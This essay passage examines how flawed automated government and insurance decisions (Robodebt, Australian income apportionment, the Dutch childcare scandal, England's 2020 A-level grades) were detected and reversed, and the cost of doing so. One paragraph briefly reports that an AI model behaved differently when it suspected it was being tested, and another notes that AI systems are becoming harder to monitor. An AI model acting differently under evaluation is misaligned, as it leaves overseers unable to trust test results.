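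Most of the wrong debts also had a plausible explanation other than income averaging, such as a letter sent to an old address or payslips missing because a former employer had gone out of business. The online system had real faults too. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice when employers' names did not match. In the complaints, averaging was mixed up with all of these problems. In 2017 the Ombudsman made eight recommendations, mostly about clearer letters, better support and staff training. The department accepted them all, and could carry them out without giving up averaging.

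Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set a debt aside, were better placed to see the shared flaw. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave his first ruling on Robodebt in March 2017. He says in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* that he thought the issue was simple almost from the beginning. He and other members set debts aside because an average was not evidence of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight.

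The department disagreed with these rulings but appealed none of them, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). One official had warned in an email that letting such a decision stand would "open up Pandora's box". The rulings had little effect on other cases, because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department obtained other evidence for the person who had won and kept averaging for everyone else. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports.

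The delay lasted longer partly because a single decision was easy to reverse. An agency that can easily cancel one debt can settle with the people most likely to expose the flaw. The department tried this with Masterton, but Deanna Amato brought a second case, which ended with the court declaring that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

### Why appeals are a weak signal

A low number of appeals can be weak evidence that decisions are sound, though organisations often treat it as a sign that they are. American figures on Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled people, illustrate this. Its insurers require advance approval for some treatments, and some insurers use AI to review the requests. The published figures combine decisions made by people and by software.

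Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

About 80% of appeals succeeded, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. The percentages imply about 470,000 appeals, of which 380,000 succeeded, and 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. The low end of the range assumes that all 3.6 million were correct, and the high end assumes that they were all wrong.

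Even the 9% figure is based on the assumption that every successful appeal corrected a mistake. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than those who don't, or more help and energy. Appeals succeeded 51% of the time at Kaiser, where patients appealed 1.6% of refusals, and 95.5% of the time at Centene. We can't tell from these rates alone whether Centene makes worse decisions, receives worse paperwork or is more willing to reverse its decisions.

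A new flaw could go unnoticed in such totals. Suppose it causes 20,000 wrong refusals in a year and people appeal them at the usual rate. That adds 2,300 appeals to the existing 470,000, or about half a percent. The share of refusals that people appeal rose from 7.5% to 11.5% between 2019 and 2024, so a change that small would not stand out. If all 2,300 appeals concerned the same treatment, the increase would be noticeable in a count by treatment, but the data that insurers had to send the government for those years did not include such a count.

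### The arithmetic of rare flaws

An organisation that checks decisions at random does not have to wait for complaints, but it may still take a long time to find a rare flaw. Suppose that a flaw affects 1 decision in 1,000 and that staff check 500 random decisions a week. The chance that they see at least one affected decision in a given week is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39$$

or 39%. In most weeks they see none. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, they need about 3,000 checks, which take six weeks.

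One wrong decision is not enough to reveal a pattern. Suppose that another 2% of decisions contain unrelated mistakes. The staff would find about ten of those a week, and one decision affected by the flaw every two weeks. After ten weeks they would have about 105 wrong decisions, and somebody would have to notice that five of them had the same cause. If the system makes 100,000 decisions a day, the flaw would by then have affected about 7,000 people.

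The calculation also assumes that the staff recognise a wrong decision when they see one. If they miss half of the wrong decisions, finding five takes 20 weeks instead of ten. If they apply the same faulty rule as the system, they will never find any. Robodebt was closer to this second case, and its flaw was common. By the department's figures, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system by late January 2017 had debts that relied on averaging, so even a small random sample would have contained several such debts. The Ombudsman's office examined the rules and still concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information available.

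Finding the flaw in tests before launch would avoid the delay. But a modern AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so good results before launch are weaker evidence than they look. When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior.

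### Would monitoring and central logs shorten the delay?

Organisations that use AI today can watch it much more closely than anyone watched Robodebt. A second AI could read all 100,000 decisions a day instead of 500 a week, so it would see about 100 examples of a flaw affecting 1 in 1,000 decisions on the first day. A central log could connect complaints made to different offices. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that can detect mistakes and trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but says that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. The institute's tests of models before release also indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

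Good monitoring could help people see much sooner that many errors share a cause. Logs would also help staff sort the decisions once the system had stopped. Robodebt's records had no marker for debts that used averaging, so staff had to examine the debts one at a time, which took until about May 2020. Manthorpe concluded that reliable markers would have reduced the work and the harm.

But a monitor can find a flaw only if it compares decisions with the right standard. Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, so a monitor that checked each debt against the written rules would have found nothing wrong with income averaging. To find the flaw, it would have had to compare the rules with the legislation, as the lawyers did in 2014.

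Even when a monitor finds a flaw, people may also fail to act on it. If a monitor had identified averaging as the common flaw on the first day of bulk debt-raising, and the government had then taken as long to stop as it did after the Council of Social Service's letter, the scheme would still have lasted almost three years, rather than more than four. An earlier warning might have met less resistance because the government would have had fewer debts to defend, but the 2014 legal advice came before any debts existed and did not prevent the launch.

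Robodebt may be an unusually bad example. Few organisations mislead an ombudsman, and flaws found and fixed within a week do not lead to public inquiries, so the well-documented cases probably make the usual delay look longer than it is. But the same agencies were later slow to disclose another problem in how they assigned income to benefit periods. They learned of it in October 2020, and the Ombudsman did not hear of it until February 2023, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia and the Department of Social Services*. By then the agencies had identified about 100,000 cases that it might have affected.

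The time between finding a flaw and stopping the system can be shortened only if the findings reach someone who has the authority to stop it and little reason to defend it. Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would help. It called for the agencies to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and for the tribunal's successor to publish significant first-level decisions on benefits. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, though the recommendation does not mention a power to halt them.

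## The work of deciding cases again

After an organisation stops using a flawed system, somebody still has to decide the past cases again. The organisation's reversal capacity, the $m$ in the waiting-time model, is the number of past decisions it can review and correct each day with its staff, data and legal powers. Staff have to find the affected cases, trace the people, recover old evidence, recalculate, pay refunds and hear appeals, though the model treated all of this as a single task. Hiring more people to recalculate debts doesn't increase capacity if nobody can find the payslips they need.

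Australia's government has estimated what it would take to redo one very large class of decisions, those involving income apportionment, the problem that its benefits agencies were slow to disclose to the Ombudsman. By 2025 the agencies had raised their estimate of the debts it might have affected to 5.5 million. The cause was a rule that officials had applied for decades, not an AI system.

### How officials miscounted wages

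Until December 2020, Australian law required officials to count a benefit recipient's wages in the fortnight when that person "first earned, derived or received" them. But payslips often didn't show which days someone had worked, and employers' pay periods often didn't match the benefit fortnights. Officials therefore spread the total on a payslip evenly over the days it covered, even if this moved some of the money into a different benefit fortnight. Robodebt's software had spread a whole year's income in a similar way. Spreading one payslip over its pay period usually caused smaller errors, but the law generally didn't allow that either.

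The errors went in both directions. Suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar of wages above A$150. A payslip covers the last week of one benefit fortnight and the first week of the next, and the recipient did all the work in the second week. If she earned A$600, her benefit should fall by A$225. Spreading the wages evenly puts A$300 in each fortnight and takes away A$75 twice, so she loses A$75 too little. If she earned A$1,600, she should lose one whole payment of A$500. Spreading the wages puts A$800 in each fortnight and takes away A$325 twice, so she loses A$150 too much.

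In *Miscalculation*, an article for Australia's parliament, Klapdor works through a similar case in which the rule creates a debt of A$62.70 over four weeks. He reports that officials have traced the unlawful practice back to at least 1991 but don't know when or why it started. He adds that it probably affected many of the debts that the Robodebt programs calculated from payslips. Those debts had escaped the flaw in Robodebt, but calculating them from payslips exposed them to the older unlawful practice.

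The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, a 2025 analysis of the government's options, counted 5.5 million potentially affected debts, which belonged to about 3 million people and were worth A$4.4 billion. The debts were 19 years old on average, half were for A$330 or less, and people had already repaid 97% of all the debts in full. The count leaves out debts already overturned, debts of people who had died, and debts missing from the records, which go back only to 1993.

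### What recalculation would take

The agency's records don't show which of the 5.5 million debts relied on income apportionment, so the only way to find out is to open each file. Staff at Services Australia, as the benefits agency is now called, did this for a sample of 970 debts and found that 614, or 63%, were affected. Only 409 of those files contained enough information to recalculate the debt. On recalculation, 272 debts fell, 126 rose and 11 stayed the same. The median change was less than A$100, and in more than 90% of cases the person still owed something.

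The sample is only a rough guide because it covered payments after 2003 and staff did not ask employers or banks for missing records. Asking would have allowed more recalculations, but files from the 1990s would probably have allowed fewer. Klapdor, describing earlier samples released under freedom of information law, reports that staff could recalculate only a small proportion of the affected cases.

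Since most of the suspect debts are affected, finding them would be a small part of the work. Services Australia told the Department of Social Services that a full recalculation takes an average of 7.5 hours for a simple debt and 30 hours for a complex one. If 63% of the debts needed recalculating, the total would be between

$$5.5\text{ million} \times 0.63 \times 7.5 \approx 26\text{ million hours}$$

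and

$$5.5\text{ million} \times 0.63 \times 30 \approx 104\text{ million hours}$$

At 1,700 working hours a year, that is roughly 15,000 to 61,000 staff-years. A team of 3,000 officials would need 5 to 20 years, depending on the mix of simple and complex debts. If each of the other 2 million debts took an hour to rule out, that would add about 1,200 staff-years.

The department had some reason to emphasise the difficulty, because it preferred another solution. In *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), the Office of Impact Analysis rated the department's analysis "adequate", the second-lowest of four grades, and would have liked more detail on costs and benefits. But even if a recalculation took an average of 1.5 hours, a fifth of the lower estimate, the work would still take about 3,000 staff-years.

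Recalculating the debts would also cost far more than most of the corrections are worth. The department values business staff time at A$85.17 an hour. If an official's time costs the same, a simple recalculation costs about A$640 and typically changes the debt by less than A$100. The whole exercise would cost between A$2.2 billion and A$8.9 billion in staff time, or between half and twice the value of all 5.5 million debts.

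That leaves out the work for everyone else, which the department put at A$1,422 million over ten years, most of it for employers and banks. It assumed that they would receive 2.6 million requests for old records and spend four hours on each. It also assumed that the 3 million people with debts would spend an average of four hours each on letters, forms and evidence, and that 90,000 of them would spend another 20 hours each on an appeal. Some employers no longer exist. More than half the debts belong to people who have left the benefits system, so the agency may not have their current addresses or bank details.

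The waiting-time model allowed for recruiting more reviewers, but the department doubted that this would work, because recalculating old debts takes expertise that new recruits lack. Services Australia would have to take experienced staff away from current claims, so people who needed benefits now would wait longer while officials corrected debts from 2005. AI might speed up the reading of payslips, but it couldn't recover missing ones.

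### Years without a right answer

For much of the time after the agencies recognised the problem, their staff couldn't have recalculated the debts confidently, because nobody had settled which method was lawful. Senators asked about the practice in October 2020, and in early 2021 a tribunal rejected it in some cases and accepted it in others. Services Australia stopped raising debts for the affected years in mid-2021 and paused many reviews, but it kept collecting existing debts until October 2023.

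A test case then took about 15 months to get through a tribunal and the Federal Court. Dino (2026), in *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*, describes the case of Matthew Chaplin, who worked casually at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance in 2014 and 2015. His weekly payslips gave his total hours and pay but not the days he had worked. He had also reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. He argued that the department could not count wages at all if it couldn't tell in which fortnight he had earned them.

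In *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, Rudge and O'Donovan (2026) described the appeal as the first social security case to reach the High Court in more than a decade. The appeal concerned how to treat wages when there is no longer evidence of when someone earned them. The Federal Court had sided with the department in July 2025, and the High Court did the same in June 2026. The High Court held that if officials can't tell when someone earned the money, they must count it in the fortnight when the person received it.

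This gave the department a workable rule but did not recover the lost evidence. If someone worked in one fortnight and was paid in the next, the rule would count her wages in the second. In such cases, a recalculation would replace an unlawful approximation with a lawful one.

In the meantime, unresolved cases had piled up. The agency had paused recovery of 148,000 debts, worth A$1.1 billion and owed by about 82,000 people. It had also paused 16,000 formal reviews and 6,000 requests for an explanation. Some people told the agency that the unresolved debt had affected a job or a loan application.

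### Parliament changes the law instead

The department compared six options. Senior officials scored each option's fairness and speed from −3 to +3 for each of six groups, including people with affected debts, employers and the general public.

| Option | Ten-year cost to people, businesses and community groups | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the debts paused | None added | −3 |
| Waive and refund every potentially affected debt | Saves A$18.2 million | −1 |
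| Find and recalculate every affected debt | A$1,422 million | −8 |
| Make the method lawful in retrospect | A$2.8 million | +1 |
| Make it lawful and waive up to A$200 of each paused debt | Saves about A$0.8 million | +1 |
| Make it lawful and offer payments to people who apply | A$58.7 million | +2 |

Recalculation, the only option that would have reversed the decisions one by one, scored worse than doing nothing. The costs in the table exclude the government's own staff, refunds and payments, so they understate the difference between recalculating the debts and changing the law. The choice between changing the law and waiving the debts was much closer. Before rounding, the officials' ratings add up to +0.5 for changing the law to make the method lawful and −0.5 for a full waiver.

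In late 2025 Parliament chose the last option in the table. It changed the legal standard for judging the affected debt decisions, and nobody recalculated the debts. According to the Department of Social Services' *Validation of the historical use of income apportionment*, the decisions are now valid and enforceable. Someone whom officials had overcharged by A$150 in 2010 was still A$150 worse off, but the law no longer treated the charge as a mistake.

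The new law does not cover Robodebt's averaging of tax data. *Chapter 1* of the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee's report on the bill explains that the law does apply to future decisions about the old years. Officials must first look for evidence of when someone earned the money. If they can't find any but know the pay period, they must use income apportionment. The method the courts endorsed, counting wages when the person received them, comes third.

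The payments are flat-rate compensation. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* sets them at the full amount of the debt for debts below A$200, and at A$200, A$400 or A$600 for larger ones. The amount depends on the size of the debt, not on how wrong it was, so someone officials undercharged can receive as much as someone they overcharged. The scheme covers only debts for periods since September 2003. CSMC (2026), an Australian organisation for single mothers, warns that payment is not automatic and doesn't cancel the debt, which the agency may start collecting again.

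Even this shortcut needs a lot of staff to check whether income apportionment is likely to have affected each debt. The department expected applications from 900,000 people covering 1.6 million debts, of which roughly 1 million would qualify, and allowed until June 2029 to process them. If that forecast is right, the payments will cover fewer than a third of the affected debts. Applications opened on January 30, 2026 and close a year later, with an extra year for people in special circumstances. In a statement after the High Court's judgment in June, the department's secretary invited people to apply but did not say how many had done so (Lye, 2026).

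### Was it the work or the money?

The government argued that the old method came from an honest misunderstanding, used real payslips and usually made little difference. Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, pointed out that up to a third of the people affected had ended up with a lower debt. Reversing every decision would have meant telling those people, perhaps 20 years later, that they should have paid more.

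Critics told the Senate inquiry that the government had chosen the wrong way to avoid deciding the cases again. The Australian Greens' *Additional Comments* collect many of their objections. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar, argued that laws validating past unlawful action encroach on people's rights and should be passed only in exceptional cases. Anglicare Australia, a charity network, objected that the payments are capped at A$600 however much someone lost. The Australian Council of Social Service had wanted the debts waived. It welcomed the payments but thought a year was too short to claim them, since some Robodebt refunds had still not reached people. At least 159 criminal prosecutions had relied on debts calculated this way, and Rudge was unsure whether accepting a payment would affect someone's right to appeal a conviction.

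The Greens also argued that the law saves little work, because people can still ask for reviews that involve recalculation. This objection is weak because the department expected about 3% of people to appeal a recalculated debt, and reviewing the cases of people who ask is far less work than reviewing millions of files.

Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres, made a better argument, that the government should waive all the potentially affected debts as a class. Like validation, a waiver would avoid the 26 million hours of recalculation, so that workload is not a reason to choose validation over a waiver. The department replied that a waiver would still take thousands of staff many years to find people and confirm their bank details. It would also refund about A$4 billion, much of it to people who really had been overpaid.

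The first reply concerns the capacity to reverse decisions, but the second concerns money and fairness. The shortage of staff explains even less about the 148,000 unpaid debts. Officials could have cancelled the unpaid balances without finding people's bank details, although refunding earlier instalments would have taken more work. The government decided to resume collection mainly because it believed most of these people owed the money. The Senate committee recommended passing the bill, and the opposition Coalition supported the bill's aim.

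Income apportionment is therefore good evidence that an agency may be unable to decide millions of cases again one by one. It is weaker evidence that nothing could have been done for the people affected, since the government turned down a more generous option.

### The Dutch recovery operation

The Netherlands did try to examine each case. For years, its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often because of a missing document or another small mistake. It demanded that they repay everything they had received, which for some was tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used an early machine-learning model to score applications for risk and help choose which ones officials should check. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. It was only one cause of the scandal, because officials made the demands, under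 a harsh reading of the law, and found many of the families through other investigations. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The recovery operation began in 2020. Each parent who applies gets a quick test first, and anyone who passes it receives €30,000. A full assessment then determines whether the authority wronged the parent and whether it owes them more. Parents can object to the result, appeal to a court and claim for further damage, such as lost income.

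The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's written answers to questions from the lower house, reports that the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025. By March 2026, more than five years after the operation began, nearly 70,000 parents had received the result of a full assessment, and almost all the full assessments were finished.

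Building the office took most of that time. It had the equivalent of 420 full-time staff in January 2021, 1,092 a year later, 1,460 in 2023, 2,122 in 2024 and 2,320 in 2025. If staffing changed steadily between those dates, the office used about 8,000 staff-years from 2021 to 2025, or roughly one for every nine parents assessed. This average is crude because the staff also handled objections, debts and payments to children, and other organisations did part of the work. Even with a government willing to pay, the office took four years to reach its full size, so parents who applied at the start did so before most of the staff had been hired.

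Keeping staff was also difficult. In 2025 about 2.2% of them left each month by the government's count, which excluded departures under its plan to shrink the office. At that rate, an office of 2,000 has to hire and train more than 500 people a year to stay the same size.

The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, but much of this went to parents and their children or paid off their debts. The government expected administration to take about a quarter of the €4.3 billion it had budgeted from 2026 onward.

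The office still missed deadlines despite the added money and staff. Courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%. A judge's order can move one parent up the queue, but it adds no reviewers, so when thousands of parents have such orders, most still have to wait.

### The errors of a quick test

The quick test was a sensible way to get money to people before the office could examine their cases properly. But it wrongly rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims of the first system, about a third of all recognised victims.

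These mistakes were discovered because rejected parents went on to the full assessment without first having to win an appeal. If the quick test had been final, the office would have finished much sooner but left many of the 14,805 with nothing. A fast first check can shorten the wait for people who pass it, but the office still needs enough staff to reassess everyone who fails.

The full assessment seems to have been much more accurate. By March 2026 the office had recognised only 92 parents on objection after the full assessment rejected them. That number could still rise, because 8,703 objections of all kinds were open at the end of 2025.

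Those objections arose partly because the office was completing assessments. Almost 14,000 parents objected to a rejection, or about 20 for every 100 full assessments. At that rate, an office that completes 100 assessments a day has to hear about 20 objections a day. If it can hear only 10, the backlog grows by 10 a day, and hiring more assessors makes it grow faster. The committee that advises on objections took an average of 21 weeks, although the legal limit for the whole decision is 12 weeks, or 18 with an extension.

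Supplying parents with their old files had also caused delays. Staff have to black out other people's details first, and some files run to more than 1,000 pages. In 2025 this took an average of 91 days. By early 2026 staff had cut it to 45 days, and the government no longer considered it a bottleneck.

By then the hardest remaining work was calculating further damage. Nearly 20,000 parents had applied for this compensation, but only about 3,300 had completed the process. The government had aimed for 14,000 settlements a year through a foundation that helps parents prepare their claims. It abandoned that target as unrealistic and agreed on 4,650 for 2026, which would take about 120 full-time damage analysts. It still hoped to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027, but warned that slow objections or a surge of complicated claims could delay this.

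The Dutch task involved far fewer people than recalculating Australian debts, but it was much harder per person because staff had to work out what years of false accusations had done to a family. The recovery office began to shrink in 2025 as the assessments came to an end. It was retraining some of its staff, because learning to assess parents had not automatically prepared them for the work that came next.

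## Later decisions that depend on the wrong ones

One wrong decision can cause others. A Dutch parent ordered to repay €20,000 of childcare benefit might fall behind on the rent and lose the tenancy, and a bank might then refuse a loan because of the debt. Ending the tenancy and refusing the loan are dependent decisions, meaning later decisions or actions that took an earlier decision as given. If the tax authority later cancels the debt, it corrects its own file, but the landlord may already have let the flat to someone else.

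Some dependent decisions follow automatically. Because SSI brings automatic enrolment in TennCare, a mistake that ends someone's SSI can put their health coverage at risk, even if TennCare does everything right. Similarly, if a second agency has copied an incorrect debt record into its own database, correcting the original won't correct the copy unless someone kept a list of who received it.

The waiting-time model included only the original errors and one office's staff, so it left out the work of correcting later decisions that depended on those errors. That office usually cannot order a bank to reconsider a loan or a landlord to give back a flat.

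### How databases undo dependent work

Database theory has an exact version of the problem. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a unit. It either commits, which makes its changes permanent, or aborts, and the database undoes them. Suppose transaction $T_1$ changes an account balance from £100 to £500. Before $T_1$ commits, $T_2$ reads the new balance and approves a £400 payment, and $T_3$ reads the approval and orders some goods. If $T_1$ then aborts, the account never held £500, so the database has to undo $T_2$ and then $T_3$ as well, which is called a cascading rollback.

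It works only if $T_2$ and $T_3$ have not committed. Otherwise the database is left with a permanent payment based on a balance that never existed. A recoverable schedule prevents this by making each transaction wait to commit until every transaction it has read from has committed. If $T_j$ reads something that $T_i$ wrote, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the times at which they commit, then the rule is

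$$c_i < c_j$$

Under this rule $T_2$ can still read the £500 early, so the database may still have to undo $T_2$. A stricter rule lets transactions read only committed data. That prevents cascades, but $T_2$ has to wait even to read the balance.

Such waits are a nuisance when a transaction takes hours. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run between the steps. If the saga fails partway, the database runs compensating transactions to repair what it has already done. A travel agent's system might book a flight and then a hotel, find that no hire car is available, and cancel both bookings. But another customer may have seen that the flight was full and paid more to travel a day later, and cancelling the first booking doesn't get that money back. In other cases, releasing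 an unused seat may restore everything that matters, so "compensating" covers both full and partial repairs.

All these methods have rough counterparts in administration. A cascading rollback would mean reopening the loan refusal and the eviction along with the debt. Under the rule for recoverable schedules, a landlord could start eviction proceedings over a disputed debt but couldn't complete them until the appeal was over. Under the stricter rule, a credit agency would list only debts that could no longer be appealed. A saga would be closest to what a conscientious agency can do afterwards, which is to cancel the debt, send a correction to the credit agency and help the family find another flat.

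The comparison fails in several places, mostly because people cannot be rolled back the way transactions can. A database can discard $T_2$ and rerun it a moment later with the right balance, and nobody is worse off. But a family that has moved into the empty flat has done nothing wrong, and its claim to stay is as good as the evicted family's claim to return. Evicting the new family would repeat on a larger scale what happened in the file experiment, when restoring a saved copy erased a second writer's work.

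A database can also record which transactions read which data, while an agency may not know who relied on its decision. Administrative decisions also have no reliable point at which they become final. In the income apportionment case, most people had paid their debts long before the Australian government had to decide whether those debts were valid. Making everyone wait until a decision is final would therefore do its own harm. Delaying a transaction does little harm, but a tenant who waits a year for a landlord's answer needs somewhere to live in the meantime.

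### How many decisions depend on each error?

Dependent decisions can multiply quickly. Suppose that every decision in a chain, including the original error, feeds two new ones each quarter. There are 3 decisions after one quarter, 9 after two, 27 after three and 81 after a year, so the error has 80 dependents. If each decision feeds $b$ new ones a quarter, the number of dependents after $q$ quarters is

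$$(1+b)^q - 1$$

If $b = 2$, then after a year 28.8 million decisions would depend on the 360,000 errors in the earlier example. Smaller values of $b$ give very different results.

| New decisions fed by each decision per quarter | Dependents per error after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 6,560 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 24.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most decisions probably belong near the bottom of the table. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay a £40 dental bill, the patient usually pays it and nothing else follows. Chains of dependent decisions also end, because a person has only one tenancy to lose and applies for a limited number of loans. A later decision that relied on an error might also have been the same without it, since the bank might have refused the loan anyway.

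So the number has to be measured for each class of decisions, by someone who can see both the original decisions and the ones that relied on them. UK university admissions nearly meet this requirement, because one organisation, UCAS, handles applications to most full-time undergraduate courses. In August 2020, UCAS could count the decisions that had relied on a large set of grades the government had just withdrawn.

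### The 2020 A-level grades

Many English students take exams called A levels at 18 to get into university. Universities make offers months beforehand, conditional on certain grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, replaced them with a statistical formula, which was not AI in the modern sense.

The executive summary of Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the formula worked. Teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked their students in each subject. The formula used a school's past results, adjusted for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams, to predict how many of each grade the school should get in a subject. The ranking then determined who got which grade.

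Suppose a school has 20 history students and the formula predicts two A\* grades, the highest, and four As. If the teachers have given five students an A\*, the top two in the ranking keep it and the next three drop to an A, however good their work is. If a school had entered fewer than 15 students across the current and past years, the formula gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical model could reliably predict grades for such small groups.

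Ofqual wanted 2020 grades to be worth as much as those from any other year. Teachers tended to be optimistic, and their grades alone would have raised the share of A\*s from 7.7% to 13.9%. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the formula lowered 39.1% of teachers' 718,276 A-level grades, raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. About two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered.

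Students received these results on Thursday, August 13, and the government withdrew them the following Monday. The UK Government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* explains that students would instead get their teachers' grade, or the formula's if it was higher. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

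Ministers had first planned to let students appeal using their mock exam results. In evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee, published as *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said that this would have taken time and put university places at risk. Changing every grade by rule avoided a queue of appeals. The original grades stood for four days, compared with more than four years for Robodebt.

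Nobody can tell how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because the exams that might have settled it never took place. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students, each with an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 would have a bad day and miss it. The formula effectively selected those 200 in advance. Taylor conceded that all 1,000 could reasonably consider themselves A-grade students. The effect on university places is easier to establish.

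### What the new grades could not restore

UCAS (2020) received the revised grades on August 19 and found that 160,000 students in England had higher grades than before. About 100,000 of them already had a place at their first-choice university, partly because universities had been flexible with students who narrowly missed their offers. Of the other 60,000, about 15,000 now met the A-level conditions of the first-choice offer they had lost the week before.

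Roughly one upgraded student in eleven had lost a first-choice place that the new grades would have secured. This supports the objection that most errors change nothing later on, at least for university places, but the count leaves out other outcomes, such as jobs and apprenticeships. Of the 15,000, 90% had chosen one of the more selective universities, where the losses were hardest to repair.

Some of those places were already taken. Times Higher Education's *Government agrees to fund extra medical places in England* (2020) reports warnings from universities and medical schools that courses where the government limits student numbers, such as medicine, had filled up when the first results came out. To admit someone it had rejected on Thursday, a medical school would have had to exceed its limit or take a place away from a student who had accepted it in good faith. A database would have undone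 all the admissions since Thursday and rerun them with the new grades.

The government added places instead. It said on August 17 that it would remove the general limits on student numbers, and three days later it lifted the caps on medicine, dentistry, veterinary science and teacher training. Universities agreed to honour, wherever possible, every offer whose conditions a student had met (UK Government, *Action agreed to support students into preferred universities*). If a course was full, they would offer a different course or a place the following year.

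For most students this worked. UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020) reports that by September 11, 87% of the students who now met their conditions had a place at their first or backup choice or at a comparable university, and fewer than 10% had no place. The 87% includes students who settled for a comparable university, so the share who regained exactly what they had lost must be lower.

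Others had to wait a year. UCAS's *What happened to the COVID cohort?* covers 12,235 UK 18-year-olds who had originally applied to start in 2020 and whose first-choice place came through only after their grades were raised. Of these, 1,520 (12.4%) deferred, compared with about 4% in a normal year, which makes about 1,000 more deferrals than past rates would predict. UCAS cautions that some may have chosen to defer because of the pandemic, but the estimate also leaves out students who kept a place elsewhere because their first choice could only take them in 2021.

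The Department for Education's *Package of support for students who have to defer their studies* (2020) described deferral as a last resort. It pointed students toward paid work in hospitals and as tutors, free online courses and a week of virtual work experience in the civil service. This was compensation, in the terms used for Davis's operation, because a student with a new grade still could not start in 2020 on a course that had no room until 2021.

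The four days of wrong grades caused only part of the shortage. Universities had made their offers expecting the usual spread of results, but the teachers' grades were much higher, so some courses would have had too many qualified students even if the government had used those grades from the start. The delay made this worse because universities had promised places to other people in the meantime. The admissions figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

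Other decisions then depended on the correction. According to UCAS, the more selective universities took 18,480 more students than the year before, a 12% rise, much of it very late in the season. Tuckett, Perrott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond teacher assessed grades*, point out that this freed places at less selective universities, which would probably have filled them with students who had lower grades. They expected more students to end up on courses that were demanding given their earlier results, but the share on courses that roughly matched those results hardly changed, at 67% in 2019 and 66% in 2021. One possible explanation is that the higher grades also brought in students who would not otherwise have gone to university, which pushed everyone else up the ranking used to measure the match.

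Some students gained more than others from the correction. The University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects* describes a study that compared final grades with the predictions teachers had made before the pandemic. Grades in 2020 were about a third of a grade higher than expected from the usual gap between predictions and results, and the increase was largest at private schools. Larger increases gave applicants a better chance of getting their first-choice course. By the time anyone could measure this, the students had long since taken up their places, and removing them would have punished them for relying on what the government had told them.

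### When courts leave an unlawful measure in force

Courts face the same conflict when they find a measure unlawful after people have arranged their affairs around it. An American court normally cancels, or vacates, a regulation it finds unlawful. But it can instead send the regulation back to the agency for repair and leave it in force in the meantime, which lawyers call remand without vacatur.

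The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), in which companies challenged the fees the commission charged them. The commission had not adequately explained how it divided its costs, but cancelling the fees would have forced it to refund money that it probably could not collect again. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, therefore left the fees in place. In *Remand without vacatur in a changing environment*, Slottje describes the resulting test as a balance between a measure's legal faults and the hardship that cancelling it may cause.

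The D.C. Circuit (2020) applied the doctrine to the 2016 rates that ships on the Great Lakes had to pay for pilots. The Coast Guard had not properly supported parts of those rates, but the court let them stand, though it called this remedy the exception rather than the rule. Some lawyers doubt that courts have the power to do this. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the statute tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action.

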